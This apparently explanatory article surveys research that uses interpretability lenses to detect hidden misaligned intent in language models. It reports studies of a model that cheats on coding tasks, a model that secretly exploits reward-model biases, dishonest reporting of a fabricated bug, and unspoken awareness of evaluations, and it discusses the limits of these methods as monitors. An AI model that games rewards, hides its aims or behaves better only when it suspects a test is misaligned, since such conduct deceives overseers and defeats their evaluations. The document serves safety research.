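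Gurnee and colleagues also trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted it during a task, and then tested it without interruptions. In one test, the model had to report on a search for software bugs in which an agent had fabricated a bug. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after training, and words such as *ethical* and *honestly* became more common in the readouts. Removing the directions for 176 such tokens raised the trained model's score to 0.22. The same removal, applied to the original model as a control, left its score at 0.25, so the removal did not simply make any model less honest. On a second benchmark, it also raised the original model's score, from 0.38 to 0.48, so some of its effect there did not depend on the training.

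### Models trained to misbehave

Gurnee and colleagues also examined a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and had become misaligned more broadly. Its training began with documents describing ways to cheat, continued with coding tasks, and ended with safety training. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, they counted how often words such as *fake*, *secretly* and *trick* appeared among the J-lens's top ten tokens at the start of the reply.

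One prompt was a request for a function that checks credit-card numbers. The misaligned model's readouts included *secretly*, *fraud* and *trick*, while a comparison model without the special training had readouts such as *code* and *request*. The contrast held across the 40 prompts and was strongest when the researchers forced the reply to begin with "I".

The suspicious words appeared once the model had trained on the documents, before it had practised cheating. Gurnee and colleagues take the words as a sign of deceptive intent, but they could also be traces of what the documents were about, like the biased activations in the first secret-keeping models. The words became more common after the coding practice and less common after safety training, which is consistent with a link to behaviour, but the researchers did not remove the directions to see whether the model cheated less.

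Another model had learned to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score its answers during training, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this aim. *Reward* and *bias* were among the J-lens's top 25 tokens for this model even when the prompt was "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared there for a comparison model, and neither word appeared in the logit lens's readout of the misaligned model.

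Nanda is very impressed by this result, because discovering the aim had taken many researchers considerable work, but warns that special training on a narrow subject can make a model represent that subject all the time. This result, too, comes only from readouts, and the researchers already knew the aim when they counted these two words. An auditor who didn't know it would see them in a list that also contained *chat*, *assistant* and *bot*, and might need a comparison model to notice that they were unusual.

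### Detecting whether a model suspects a test

A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, and its written reasoning may not reveal this recognition. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5 percent of the time, up from 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned them unprompted 2.3 percent of the time, down from 11 percent for Opus 4.5.

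Gurnee and colleagues scored this kind of awareness by taking the J-lens's average log-probability for *fictional* and *simulation* and subtracting the average for 100 unrelated words. They compared this score with natural language autoencoders, in which one model describes an activation in ordinary prose and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced that method.

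The autoencoders flagged unspoken awareness at 198 of about 94,000 positions in audit transcripts. The J-lens score ranked a randomly chosen flagged position above a randomly chosen unflagged one 85.3 percent of the time (an AUC of 0.853), compared with 50 percent for guessing.

That is a strong result, but using the scores to flag positions would still produce many false alarms. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 80 percent of the flagged positions would also catch about 26 percent of the others, giving about 158 correct alarms and 24,000 false ones. The original flags also come from an imperfect reading method, so agreement with them does not prove awareness.

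Two further checks support the score. Steering the model towards or away from the idea of a test moved the score in the expected direction on all six sets of evaluations. Rewriting prompts to resemble real use lowered the score on all eleven sets tested, significantly so on eight of them.

Donnelly and colleagues wanted a label for each prompt that did not depend on another readout. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer when it believes it is in an evaluation, and to avoid discussing evaluation in its reasoning. They built each detection method on the original model, which did not know the symbol's meaning, and applied it to the trained model's activations before the symbol appeared. The table gives AUCs just before the model starts to reason:

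| Prompts | J-lens, best group of words | Best linear probe | Activation Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (conversations with real users) | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| **Median** | **0.72** | **0.66** | **0.63** |

An Activation Oracle is a copy of the original model, trained to answer questions about an activation. The best J-lens score compares words about evaluation with words about deployment. Another word group, which the paper calls the Anthropic readout, had a median of only 0.53.

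The BBH results are not very informative, because whether a prompt begins with "Answer" or "Make" predicts the symbol with an AUC of 0.973. Without them, the J-lens's median falls to 0.66 and the probe's to 0.53. The researchers also used these results to choose the best of 22 J-lens scores, ten probes and 18 oracle readouts, so all three medians are probably higher than they would be on new data. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is reliable, even though their model relies on fairly obvious cues.

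Some of the apparent errors may come from the label. The symbol is a much better indicator of cues such as a multiple-choice format than of suspicion that a request is testing the model's ethics. On Triggers, the original model's output expressed suspicion about the purpose of the prompt 27 percent of the time, but the trained model produced the symbol for only 4.8 percent of prompts. If such suspicion was still present in the trained model when it didn't produce the symbol, a lens that detected it would be counted as wrong.

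### What lenses add to monitoring

Lindsey (2026) argues in *Interpretability team priorities update* that two developments make it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

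J-lens readouts take little enough compute to use widely, since each adds only one matrix multiplication per layer to the logit lens. Nanda and colleagues fitted a lens to a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight GPUs, using only four prompts. The lens seemed to work reasonably well, although they did not check it closely.

Nanda expects the J-lens to be most useful early in an investigation, for suggesting hypotheses that other methods then test. For example, Gurnee and colleagues examined a sparse autoencoder feature that was most active on technical prose. But its J-lens readout included *fake*, *fraud* and *suspicious*, which suggested that the feature detects fabricated content. With the feature suppressed, Claude called the blackmail scenario a test in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28.

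The J-lens can also help an automated auditor. Gurnee and colleagues gave an AI agent six transcripts and 18 claims about what the model had been thinking. With J-lens readouts, the agent did about as well as with natural language autoencoders on four transcripts. It did worse on the other two, one of which concerned a model that answered a distressed English message in Russian. The autoencoder readouts indicated that the model had represented the user as Russian before the message mentioned vodka, but the J-lens showed no Russian-specific words that early. The lens may have missed this, or the autoencoder readouts may have been wrong. The reference answers came from earlier work with the autoencoders, so the scoring favoured them.

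Nanda expects many false positives and would not be surprised if the J-lens gave no help in a particular investigation, but says the same of nearly every existing interpretability method. The J++ lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey filters out spurious tokens, but this may not help with a word like *hiding*, which reflected something real in the prompt but not the behaviour an auditor would suspect.

Lenses can also miss important information, including concepts with no single-token name. Gurnee and colleagues decline to claim that monitoring J-lens directions is enough to detect misaligned plans. They warn that training could reinforce a harmful behaviour until it became automatic and no longer used those directions, much as Claude can continue a Spanish passage without using the direction for *Spanish* at the question.
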